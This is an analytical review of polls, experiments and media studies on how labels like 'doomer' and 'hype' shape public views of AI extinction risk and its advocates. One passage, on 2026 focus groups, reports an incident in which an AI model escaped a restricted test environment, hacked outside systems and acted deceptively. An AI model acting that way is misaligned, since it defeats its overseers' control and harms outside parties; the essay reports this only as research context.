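The best-known evidence for this mechanism concerns feminists and environmentalists. In *The ironic impact of activists* (2013), Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues suspected that people who see the need for social change often avoid supporting it because they dislike its campaigners. In a pilot study, 228 Americans described typical feminist and environmental activists in "overwhelmingly negative" terms, according to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*. Common answers included "man-hating" for feminists and "tree-hugger" for environmentalists. In another study, 62 undergraduates were less interested in befriending activists who staged protest rallies than those who raised money or organized social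 events.

The researchers then tested whether this dislike affects what people do. They gave 140 Americans the same article about climate change and the need to live sustainably, and varied only the writer's profile. In one version the writer held rallies outside chemical research labs, in another he organized social events to raise money for environmental groups, and in the third he didn't mention activism. People who thought the rally organizer had written the article were less motivated to recycle or take other green actions than either of the other groups. A similar experiment on students, using a feminist writer and an article on women's rights, had much the same result.

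Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, adds that two factors statistically accounted for the environmental result. Readers saw the rally organizer as more militant and eccentric, and they didn't want to associate with him. According to Priceonomics, the researchers also considered whether readers found the activist unlike themselves or expected him to think them immoral, but neither explained the results.

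Applying this to "doomer" takes some care, because an activist identity alone did no measurable damage. The fund-raiser was an activist too, and his readers were no less motivated than those whose writer had no stated cause. The damage came from a particular kind of conduct, or from the stereotype it brought to mind. Only the final study resembles a test of a label. According to Priceonomics, the researchers gave no profile and described each activist only as "typical" or "atypical". People were less willing to associate with the typical ones. This suggests that a word alone can make people reluctant if they already associate it with an unpleasant stereotype, but the study doesn't show that this reluctance changed anyone's behaviour.

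The main environmental experiment was also small, with about 47 people per group. It could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more, about three times the difference that Wood's larger experiment on "conspiracy theory" was designed to detect. Significant results from samples this small tend to exaggerate the true effect. The stereotypes may not be stable, either. Corral found in *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists* that participants had generally positive stereotypes of both groups, and Bashir conceded to Priceonomics that the results would probably have been different in the 1960s.

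### Hostile coverage and real money

A larger experiment measured donations instead of intentions. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) let 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits. Each person then read a short news-style report about climate activists. The activists' tactics were either moderate or radical, and the report's tone was either neutral or hostile. Participants then chose how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

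After adjustment for participants' other characteristics, readers of neutral reports gave 22.9 percent and readers of hostile ones gave 20.2 percent. The difference, about five pence on a full £2, narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). The plausible range runs from no effect to a loss of 5.3 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of all donations. Bechtoldt and colleagues' sample was far larger than Bashir's, so their result is a good reason to expect hostile descriptions to do only modest harm.

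Participants rated the acceptability of radical tactics at 42 out of 100 and moderate tactics at 58, yet those who read about radical tactics donated only 1.2 percentage points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can evidently disapprove of activists and still donate to their cause. However, participants donated privately, and to a charity rather than to the activists they had read about. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people act when supporting a cause would publicly associate them with an unpopular group, which is when the label "doomer" should matter most.

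In climate debates, the words used for the danger seem to affect whether people say they believe in it. Schwartz, in *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance*, describes a Cornell University study in which Americans doubted "global warming" more than "climate change", mainly because Republicans did. But the terms also differ in meaning, since a freezing winter looks like evidence against warming but not against change. There seems to be no published experiment on how people respond when climate scientists are called "alarmist", so even in the climate debate the evidence on derogatory names for people is indirect.

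### Names the movement uses for itself

Researchers have tested the friendlier names. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and donors, ran three pilot studies of how people react to effective altruism and related ideas. In one, about 2,100 Americans saw names alone, descriptions alone or both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three conditions. When people saw only the names, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well and "existential security" rather poorly, although their descriptions were nearly the same. Most of the less popular names got more neutral answers, which suggests that people didn't know what they meant. When people saw a description, they liked almost everything except longtermism.

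In another of the studies, about 1,200 Britons rated names and descriptions together. They rated "AI safety", "pandemic preparedness" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" highest, with "effective altruism" slightly lower. "Longtermism" rated lowest, and about 70 percent of people would have preferred "effective giving", the next lowest. In the remaining study, about 1,400 Americans read either a mild or a more provocative description of each cause, without its name. The provocative text about pandemics mentioned "the destruction of humanity", but people liked it as much as the mild one, which suggests that talk of catastrophe does not always put people off.

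Rethink Priorities set up six questions about these reactions on Manifold, a prediction market, and forecasters there got four wrong. They gave a 72 percent chance that Britons would prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety". Most arguments about what to call this movement rest on intuition, so that record should make people on every side less confident.

The popularity of "AI safety" suggests that "doomer" could also do harm by replacing it. When a journalist writes "doomers" instead of "AI safety researchers", the loss of a name people like might have an effect even if the insult doesn't. Rethink Priorities didn't include "doomer" in its lists, though adding it would have been easy and would have given the first direct measure of how much people dislike it.

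### How many people know the names

A label that depends on a group's bad reputation can't work on people who have never heard of the group. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 American adults which of several terms they recognized. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism and 5 percent of longtermism, but 8 percent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After asking people to explain effective altruism, the researchers concluded that only 1 to 2 percent knew what it was.

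Among people who knew of effective altruism, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. These figures are rough because only about 60 to 110 of the 5,600 respondents, or one to two percent, knew of the movement. Those who also knew of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it collapsed, rated the movement lower. Among those who hadn't heard of effective altruism, 57 percent responded positively to a short description that mentioned risks from AI, and 7 percent responded negatively. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50 percent compared with 67 percent).

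For most Americans in 2025, "effective altruist" could hardly have worked as an insult. A politician who used it would first have had to explain why it was bad. It may have had more force among officials and technology investors, who knew the movement and often had strong opinions about it.

No poll seems to have asked how many people recognize "doomer". Anyone who knows the word "doom" can guess roughly what it means, though they may take it to mean a fatalist. Recognition has probably risen since early 2025, so figures from then are a poor guide to what people know now. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed Coxon's resignation in September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the chance of extinction.

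### Whether "doomer" deters anyone

Some people who work on AI risk fear that the label drives away potential allies. The main evidence for this is Bashir's experiments, along with the movement's apparent trouble attracting outsiders. Transformer describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. But the placards were full of technical in-jokes, and Transformer attributes the movement's narrow base to its own insularity. Either the in-jokes or the insularity could keep people away even if critics never used the label.

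The opposing view is that "doomer" barely matters, because the public is already wary of AI. Android Central reported on a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which most thought AI might one day destroy humanity. In March 2026, 76 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. These polls show that years of talk about doomers hadn't persuaded most Americans that AI was harmless. They don't show that the talk had no effect, since concern might have been even higher without it. The Quinnipiac question also measured trust in AI's information, not fear of extinction.

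Both sides could be right. As in the invented petition example, a label could leave the polls unchanged and still discourage the few people who were about to join a campaign, take a job in AI safety or sign a letter.

Some people also associate with the movement without sharing its fears. Hank Green, a science presenter on YouTube, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His channel still ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, a British group that warns of this, and it drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's own videos had just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. Much of this gap must come from the size of Green's audience, but viewers can also hear the warning from a presenter whom nobody would call a doomer without feeling that they are joining the doomers. Bashir's results support using such presenters.

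## Hype, marketing and hoax

Dario Amodei and several other executives who have warned that AI could end humanity also sell it. The charge that their warnings are "hype" or "marketing" doesn't require anyone to be irrational, and it may be true of some of them, so the argument behind it should be considered separately.

### The marketing argument

Critics rarely set the argument out in full. To count against AI risk, it needs something like these premises:

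1. AI companies benefit when people believe their products could be catastrophically powerful.
2. The companies issue warnings because of that benefit.
3. A warning that someone issues for profit is poor evidence of danger.
4. There is little other evidence of danger.
5. So people have little reason to believe in AI risk.

The case that AI companies benefit from talk of danger is fairly good when it comes to investors. Serazio thinks that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, and argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. In October 2026, when he wrote this, OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March, adds that talk of danger reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, so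 its warnings evidently hadn't scared investors away.

Fear works much less well as marketing to the general public. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately admitted to being nervous about a movement to ban AI. David Sacks complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* describes companies that warned of catastrophe for years and now spend heavily on lobbying to win people over. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they seem to have failed with the public. Many of the remarks that worried Sacks were also about lost jobs, which make a better sales pitch than extinction because an employer might well pay for software that replaces staff.

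Another version of the argument is that a large company might exaggerate the danger to get rules requiring tests and paperwork that it can afford but a small rival can't. How plausible this is depends on the rules. An expensive licence for every developer would favour large companies, but a slowdown that applied only to the most advanced systems would mostly restrict the companies that build them. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, suggested almost the opposite motive when he told Axios that frankness from executives could make up for missing government rules without slowing corporate growth. Critics can find a commercial motive for almost anything a company does, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence of the particular motive they allege.

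Warnings about AI can also help to sell it without being made for that purpose. Serazio thinks they do help, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks can be real. He points out that executives and researchers called for a pause in a March 2023 letter, before the industry had made hundreds of billions of dollars of its current investments. Defenders of the warnings can cite this timing, but Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year, which makes it harder to take his signature at face value.

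Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* calls it bizarre that one industry describes AI as both inevitable and quite likely to exterminate everyone. Amodei argues that if somebody is going to build the most powerful AI, a careful company should do it before less careful ones. Both a person who sincerely believed that and a cynic would warn the public, raise money and keep building, so the companies' conduct doesn't show whether their warnings are sincere. People on LessWrong were already discussing the probability of an AI catastrophe in 2009, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

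Critics are right that a warning that helps sell products is poor evidence of danger, but they tend to conclude more from this than it supports. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives AI risk a 10 percent chance of being real and then hears an expert's warning. If experts are four times as likely to give such a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 31 percent. If the listener then learns that this expert would have given the warning either way because it sells products, the warning is no longer evidence for or against the danger, and the estimate should return to 10 percent, not fall to zero.

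### People the argument doesn't fit

The premise that there is little other evidence is the weakest, because many people who warn of AI risk have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Nate Soares runs a non-profit organization that wants the companies to stop. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of those researchers may work for AI companies, and a person can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, but support for a slowdown is unlikely to be advertising.

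The marketing accusation is harder to apply to Jacob Coxon, who wrote in his resignation post that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". His resignation is better evidence than his denial, because anyone running a marketing stunt would also deny it. The resignation isn't conclusive, since former employees of technology companies often keep shares. Critics can also allege other motives, such as donations or book sales, as Sacks did when he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". But that is a new accusation about different people, and evidence about Anthropic's finances doesn't support it.

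Some critics who call the warnings hype are also critical of the industry. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of a campaign called Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger of "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology seem powerful. Jones worries that extinction stories cover up everyday harms such as copyright theft, although the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that such stories don't make individuals worry less about present harms. He also complains that journalists repeated Hubinger's 10 percent figure without asking for evidence. This complaint is about the content of the warning, and its merit doesn't depend on whether anyone at Anthropic stands to make money.

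In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but they also think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A survey that recorded only whether people distrust AI executives would group them with people who think the whole danger is invented.

### Attacks on motives and attacks on competence

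*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on which kinds of attack most damage a scientist's claim. In the first, 439 psychology students each rated 12 claims about medicine, energy or climate. The researchers chose obscure claims or invented them, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion, and mixed in 12 unrelated items to disguise the purpose. Six of the claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of attack on the study, the scientist or both.

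In one claim, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some versions of the questionnaire added that his study had no control group, that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years, or that many researchers in his field thought him sloppy. Students rated each claim from 1 ("strongly favor") to 6 ("strongly oppose") and were told to judge its truth, not the researcher. Barnes and colleagues measured the effect of an attack as the difference between ratings of a claim with the attack and the average rating of the same claim without one. They then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults from an online panel.

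| Attack | Loss of support among students, in points | Loss among adults, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
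| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Alleging a conflict of interest lowered support by 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among adults. Alleging a flaw in the study or outright fraud had about the same effect, and the differences among these attacks were not statistically significant. The two attacks on competence had effects of 0.11 or less, none statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wood's larger experiment on the phrase "conspiracy theory" found a difference of 0.07, so an allegation about money may have several times the effect of a dismissive label.

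This makes sense, because if someone would make a claim for money whether or not it was true, the claim is not useful evidence, while a sloppy researcher is only more likely to be mistaken. A listener learns even less from mockery, because calling someone a "doomer" identifies neither an error nor a reason to mislead anyone. If the result carries over to AI, "they're trying to sell you something" should damage belief in a warning more than "they're a bunch of doomers" does. Barnes and colleagues explain their result with a theory that trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity, and suggest that attacks on ability matter less. Critics can also present a charge about money as a fair question about whether the speaker is a proper authority. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments testing the hypothesis that personal attacks seem less unreasonable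 in that form.

However, Barnes and colleagues didn't test mockery; the closest they came was "sloppy". Their attacks also differed in how detailed they were, not just in subject. Eight years as a paid consultant is a specific fact, while "sloppy" is a vague opinion attributed to unnamed colleagues. A detailed account of Martinez's mistakes might have done as much harm as the consultancy. People have also heard a good deal about AI, so a single sentence should change their views less than those of someone who has never thought about foot powder and cancer.

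A more serious difficulty is that Martinez praised the product of a company that paid him, whereas Amodei says that products like his own company's could kill everyone. Amodei's warning looks at first like an admission against his interests, and people usually have more reason to believe such admissions. A critic therefore has to convince listeners that fear of extinction is good for business before the conflict of interest can count against the warning. Serazio took an essay to make that argument, and the word "hype" alone may convince only people who already know it.

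The effect may also have a limit. In both experiments, telling people that a scientist had fabricated the data did no more damage than telling them the study was flawed, even though fabrication also discredits the scientist. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people can have little trust left to lose after one attack. If most Americans already distrust AI executives, accusing the executives of another bad motive may change little.

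### Chief executives and a real incident

Focus groups run by Engagious in the summer of 2026 suggest that conservatives give little weight to what AI executives say. To find messages that would build support for safety measures, Engagious held dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

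In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry, since they ran the companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an AI model escaped from a restricted test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious says that catastrophic risks, which had seemed like conjecture and fearmongering, now seemed plausible, and that the full narrative worked with men and women of both ideologies.

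This is what one would expect if conservatives resisted the first script because they distrusted the people it cited. People can be alarmed by something that has already happened without trusting Altman, and an embarrassing security failure is harder to dismiss as marketing. But the conservatives may have resisted for other reasons. They may have disliked these particular men, or found any prediction of catastrophe far-fetched until they heard an example. Engagious doesn't report that anyone called the warnings a sales pitch.

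The comparison between rounds is also weak evidence about cause. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it gives no sample sizes. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. People in focus groups also hear one another's opinions, so a few forceful participants can make a reaction look more common than it is. A survey experiment that randomly gave people either the executives' warning or the incident, with everything else the same, would be cheap and much more informative.

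The findings about policy are more interesting for the question of what "hype" does. Participants in the first round supported six specific proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- government tests of AI systems
- compulsory reports of incidents
- an emergency "kill switch"
- tighter export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass their own safety laws
- more local control over data centres

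Conservatives liked these proposals better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. Several of the proposals appeal to people for reasons unrelated to extinction, which is probably why the failure of the executives' warning didn't reduce support for them. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about what AI would do for health and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of its claims either.

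### Whether the public thinks the warnings are sincere

Most Americans don't seem to accept the marketing argument. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, taken when Coxon's resignation was in the news. Only 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, while about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes too far, because people who didn't call the warnings a stunt may think the executives are sincere but mistaken, or may have no opinion.

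It would be more useful to know how many of the 26 percent also belong to the third of the public that sees little danger, which Landymore's figures don't show. If all of them do, "marketing" could be mainly a reason people give for what they already believe, as Douglas and colleagues found with "conspiracy theory". But many of them might think both that the warnings are a stunt and that the danger is real, as Serazio allows.

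People are much more suspicious of the companies in general. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and 78 percent said that the companies wanted to give themselves more power. Democrats were only slightly more likely to say so than Republicans (83 percent to 75). Yet 71 percent also said that the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, so at least 49 percent must have attributed both motives to them. CBS News didn't ask why the companies warn about AI, so these answers don't measure how many people doubt the warnings. They do suggest that distrust of the companies doesn't automatically lead people to believe the danger is fake.

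### Why people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

An older survey gives some idea of what sceptics say when nobody suggests an answer. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* concerns the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. In an earlier survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 more Americans online and asked them to explain their answers. Researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

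| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Rethink Priorities reports no theme about companies' motives. The science fiction theme comes closest to ridicule, and it covers about ten people. So in 2023, most sceptics' objections seem to have had little to do with who was giving the warning. Some sceptics wouldn't have thought they opposed safety measures. One wrote that AI posed no extinction risk but "should be carefully used and monitored".

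These answers were partly a result of the statement's wording. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so people replied that nuclear war was worse, and it doesn't mention that chief executives had signed it. The sample also wasn't representative and, as Rethink Priorities points out, people aren't always aware of their real reasons. Some of the answers are also dated. One respondent took comfort in having written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Objections based on how little AI could do in 2023 are much less persuasive now. Sceptics who have dropped them may now question the companies' motives instead, and repeating the study would show whether they do.

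### Belief, trust and regulation

Calling the warnings "hype" should harm trust in the companies most, because the accusation targets that trust. Trust may already be too low to fall much further. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026. Among Republicans, it fell more, from 41 to 35 percent. No one knows how much of this decline, if any, came from accusations of hype.

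Belief in AI risk probably falls too, but mainly among people who had relied on executives' word. Barnes's results suggest that their belief could fall substantially if they accept that fear sells AI. The drop should be small among people who got the idea from Hinton or from news of an actual incident, and among conservatives like those in the focus groups, who hadn't believed the executives to begin with.

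There is little reason to expect support for regulation to fall, and it could rise. A 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey, a respondent in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, worried because she distrusted the companies, reasoning that they care about profit and so might take shortcuts on safety. This combination of distrust and worry must be common. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 60 percent held both views.

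Accusations that treat regulation itself as the motive are different, because someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to burden its smaller rivals has a reason to oppose the rules it asks for. Trump's use of "hoax" in September to allege political sabotage implies a broader reason to oppose regulation. Both "hype" and "hoax" suggest that the danger is exaggerated, but a listener who believes it is hype may want tougher rules for the companies, while one who believes it is a hoax will probably want none. An experiment could test this directly by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying only the alleged motive, from attracting investors to sabotaging the industry.

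## How news coverage uses the labels

No published study seems to have counted how often news stories call people who warn about AI risk "doomers" or a "cult", or whether the word usually comes from the reporter or from a quoted critic. The closest studies count related things, such as warnings of catastrophe, inflated promises and religious vocabulary. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) and *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examine American news from before ChatGPT, so their results are mostly of historical interest. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a dissertation at the London School of Economics, covers British coverage of extinction in the six months after ChatGPT came out. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares the risks that outlets in six countries reported. *Method, Mind,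 and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines competing frames in a much larger collection. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the social media analysis company Pulsar, counts religious words.

| Study | Texts | Period | How the texts were classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obozintsev | 64 stories from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN | 2007 to 2017 | One person looked for eight frames and a second checked a fifth of the stories |
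| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students recorded 40 features of the articles |
| Horváthová | 196 articles from 33 British newspapers | 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 | One person sorted them all and analysed five closely |
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 articles that reported harms from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the harms into seven types |
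| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets | 2018 to June 2024 (tweets to April 2023) | Software grouped words that occur in similar contexts |
| Pulsar | Social media posts, total unstated | Unstated; the posts it quotes date from 2023 and 2024 | Unstated |

None of these collections seems to extend past October 2024, so they miss Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the wave of coverage in September 2026, when the labels were probably most common.

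### How often extinction comes up

Before ChatGPT, American news about AI was mostly favourable. Of the 64 stories Obozintsev studied, 43 presented AI as social progress (67 percent, which the thesis misprints as 57), and 21, or 33 percent, presented it as a "Pandora's box" that could escape human control. The second figure is unreliable because the two coders may have agreed on that frame mostly by chance. Nine stories mentioned fictional machines such as the Terminator. Vicsek and colleagues found even less discussion of catastrophe a few years later. Only a few of the 208 articles they studied mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, while 53 percent discussed AI's shortcomings.

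The number of articles in Horváthová's collection rose over the six months and peaked in May 2023, but most of them mentioned extinction only in passing. The five that Horváthová analysed tended to quote a famous person's warning and then move on. Headlines were more dramatic. In a study by Roe and Perkins that Horváthová cites, 248 British headlines from the first five months of 2023, or 37 percent, conveyed "impending danger", though that could include dangers far short of extinction. If most readers see the warning only as one alarming sentence from Elon Musk, they have little argument to weigh against a label.

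Allaham and colleagues found a political difference in American coverage that doesn't match the current dispute well. When right-leaning outlets covered AI safety and failures, they focused on AI that could "annihilate humankind" or escape control. Left-leaning outlets focused on AI that doesn't work properly, such as chatbots with weak safeguards. So before a Republican administration began to attack doomers, some conservative outlets were publishing the same kind of warnings as the doomers. But Allaham and colleagues support the contrast between outlets with examples and give no separate count for extinction. Their sample included fewer than 500 articles from outlets they classed as right-leaning, a group that excluded centre-right outlets, and it left out paywalled articles.

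Other recent studies measure attitudes to AI itself. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) scored 1,682 European and American headlines for anxiety about AI as something autonomous and opaque. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026) sorted 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers by type of risk and by speaker. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 was more critical of AI than people had assumed. These measures don't show whether an article treats the people who warn about AI with respect or contempt.

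### Whose word it is

The clearest derogatory labels in the five articles Horváthová examined come from an opinion column. In *The Guardian*, the novelist Stephen Marche criticized "doomerism" and called talk of extinction "silly" and a distraction. He compared the fear to religious belief and argued that it works as advertising for technology companies, thus accusing the people who give the warnings of both irrationality and a hidden motive. Marche also wanted governments to regulate AI's more immediate harms. The news report among the five, in *The Independent*, simply quoted the people who had signed a warning.

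One would expect this pattern, since columnists have more freedom to insult people than reporters do. But Horváthová chose the five articles for their variety, so they can't show how common Marche's language was. Horváthová also admits to starting the project opposed to talk about distant catastrophes. The dissertation's title itself uses a label, "sci-fi-pilled", which is internet slang for someone converted by science fiction.

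Headlines are harder to classify, because editors often write them and readers may take them as the outlet's own view. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites two early examples, "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" in *The Atlantic* in June 2023 and a TechCrunch headline that November about "doomers" and "decels" (people who want to slow AI down). A critic's phrase can also spread from one outlet to another. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, coined "doom trolling" in the *New York Times* for the way technology companies talk about AI's dangers. Within a week, Moneywise credited him with the phrase in *What's 'doom trolling'*, but asked in the headline why AI leaders were "leaning so heavily into" messages that scare Americans. A researcher who counted only the phrase would record an attributed quotation and miss that Moneywise took Newport's accusation for granted in the headline.

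Vicsek and colleagues did track who was speaking, though they were studying inflated promises about AI. Such promises were rare, and usually took up a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry with a stake in the product. The tone of the whole article also varied with its sources. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71 percent mainly emphasized benefits, compared with 12 percent of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. Journalists may have picked sources to suit a story they had already planned, so the quotations don't necessarily explain the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that how often "doomer" appears will depend heavily on whom reporters call for comment.

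The same study shows why counting a word over several years can mislead. In 2021 and 2022, all three newspapers used "hype" to criticize companies for exaggerating what AI could do. By 2026, critics such as Serazio were using the word about warnings of extinction, so a graph of how often it appeared in the news would combine two different complaints.

Labels that aren't insults cause a similar problem. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that outlets filled up with doomsday scenarios in 2023 and argues that coverage should reflect the influence of rationalists and effective altruists on the debate. If reporters took this advice, they would use "effective altruist" far more often, sometimes simply to describe a source and sometimes to give readers a reason to distrust one.

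### Religious words on social media

Pulsar reports 47,000 mentions of "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in online conversation about AI and religion, with nearly 15 times more engagement per post. It doesn't say what it compared those posts with. Without the total number of posts, readers can't tell whether 47,000 mentions are a large or small share of the conversation. A few popular accounts could also have produced the higher engagement.

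Pulsar's examples show people applying the labels to different groups. Yann LeCun, an eminent AI researcher, complained that the "doomers' scaremongering" hurts people, and another technologist described the story of AI's dangers as a modern Book of the Apocalypse. The novelist Ewan Morrison used "secular cult" for the opposite camp, people who expect AI to cure hundreds of diseases. Pulsar is a useful source of examples, but its figures are a very unreliable measure of how common the labels are.

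Anthis and colleagues have a far better collection. They also interviewed AI professionals, and they identify three main debates about AI, one of which includes whether to slow AI down or speed it up. "Doomer" belongs to that debate. But software that groups words by context can't easily separate people who call themselves doomers from people who mock them. For newspaper articles, Anthis and colleagues also analysed only the text within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence", which would miss an insult later in the story. Someone could still search the full articles for each label and have human readers record who used it and about whom. This modest project would supply the basic count that nobody has published.

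### Why a count can't show an effect

Suppose such a count found that one website uses "doomer" ten times as often as another, and a poll found that the first website's readers worry much less about AI. The word might have reassured them, or people who already thought the warnings were silly might have chosen that website. The editors might also use the word because they know their readers enjoy it. Coverage can also follow opinion if journalists notice a public backlash against doomers and then start to write about it.

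People's first thoughts about AI can also differ from the most common frame in the news. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nine percent mentioned progress, 13 percent mentioned dangers such as lost jobs, surveillance or a machine takeover, and 11 percent mentioned science fiction. In the coverage the researchers examined from the following months, 55 percent presented AI as social progress and 33 percent as a Pandora's box. Frightening ideas may be easier to remember, or people may have got them from somewhere other than the news.

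Obozintsev tested the two frames in an experiment on 176 university students. They read a news article about software that recognizes emotions, in a version that described its benefits, its dangers, both or neither. Reading about the dangers did not make students more worried about AI or less inclined to think it safe. Only one of more than thirty tests gave a significant result, and one or two would be likely by chance. In that test, the benefits and dangers together produced more positive feelings than either alone would predict. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It is weak evidence about warnings of extinction, because the dangers in the article were intrusions by employers and insurers, and it did not test insults. Whichever version they had read, many students wrote about robots or AI taking over when asked what AI brought to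 mind, so a single article had to compete with strong existing associations.

### Studies that follow readers over time

Surveying the same people more than once helps separate the influence of news from opinions they already held. Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again in the autumn of 2020. Those who had said in March that they followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive of AI than those who rarely followed it. The difference was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after adjusting for earlier support, politics, education and other characteristics. This fits the idea that mostly favourable coverage makes people more supportive of AI. However, Brewer and colleagues didn't know which stories people had read, and those who seek out technology news may have become more supportive for other reasons.

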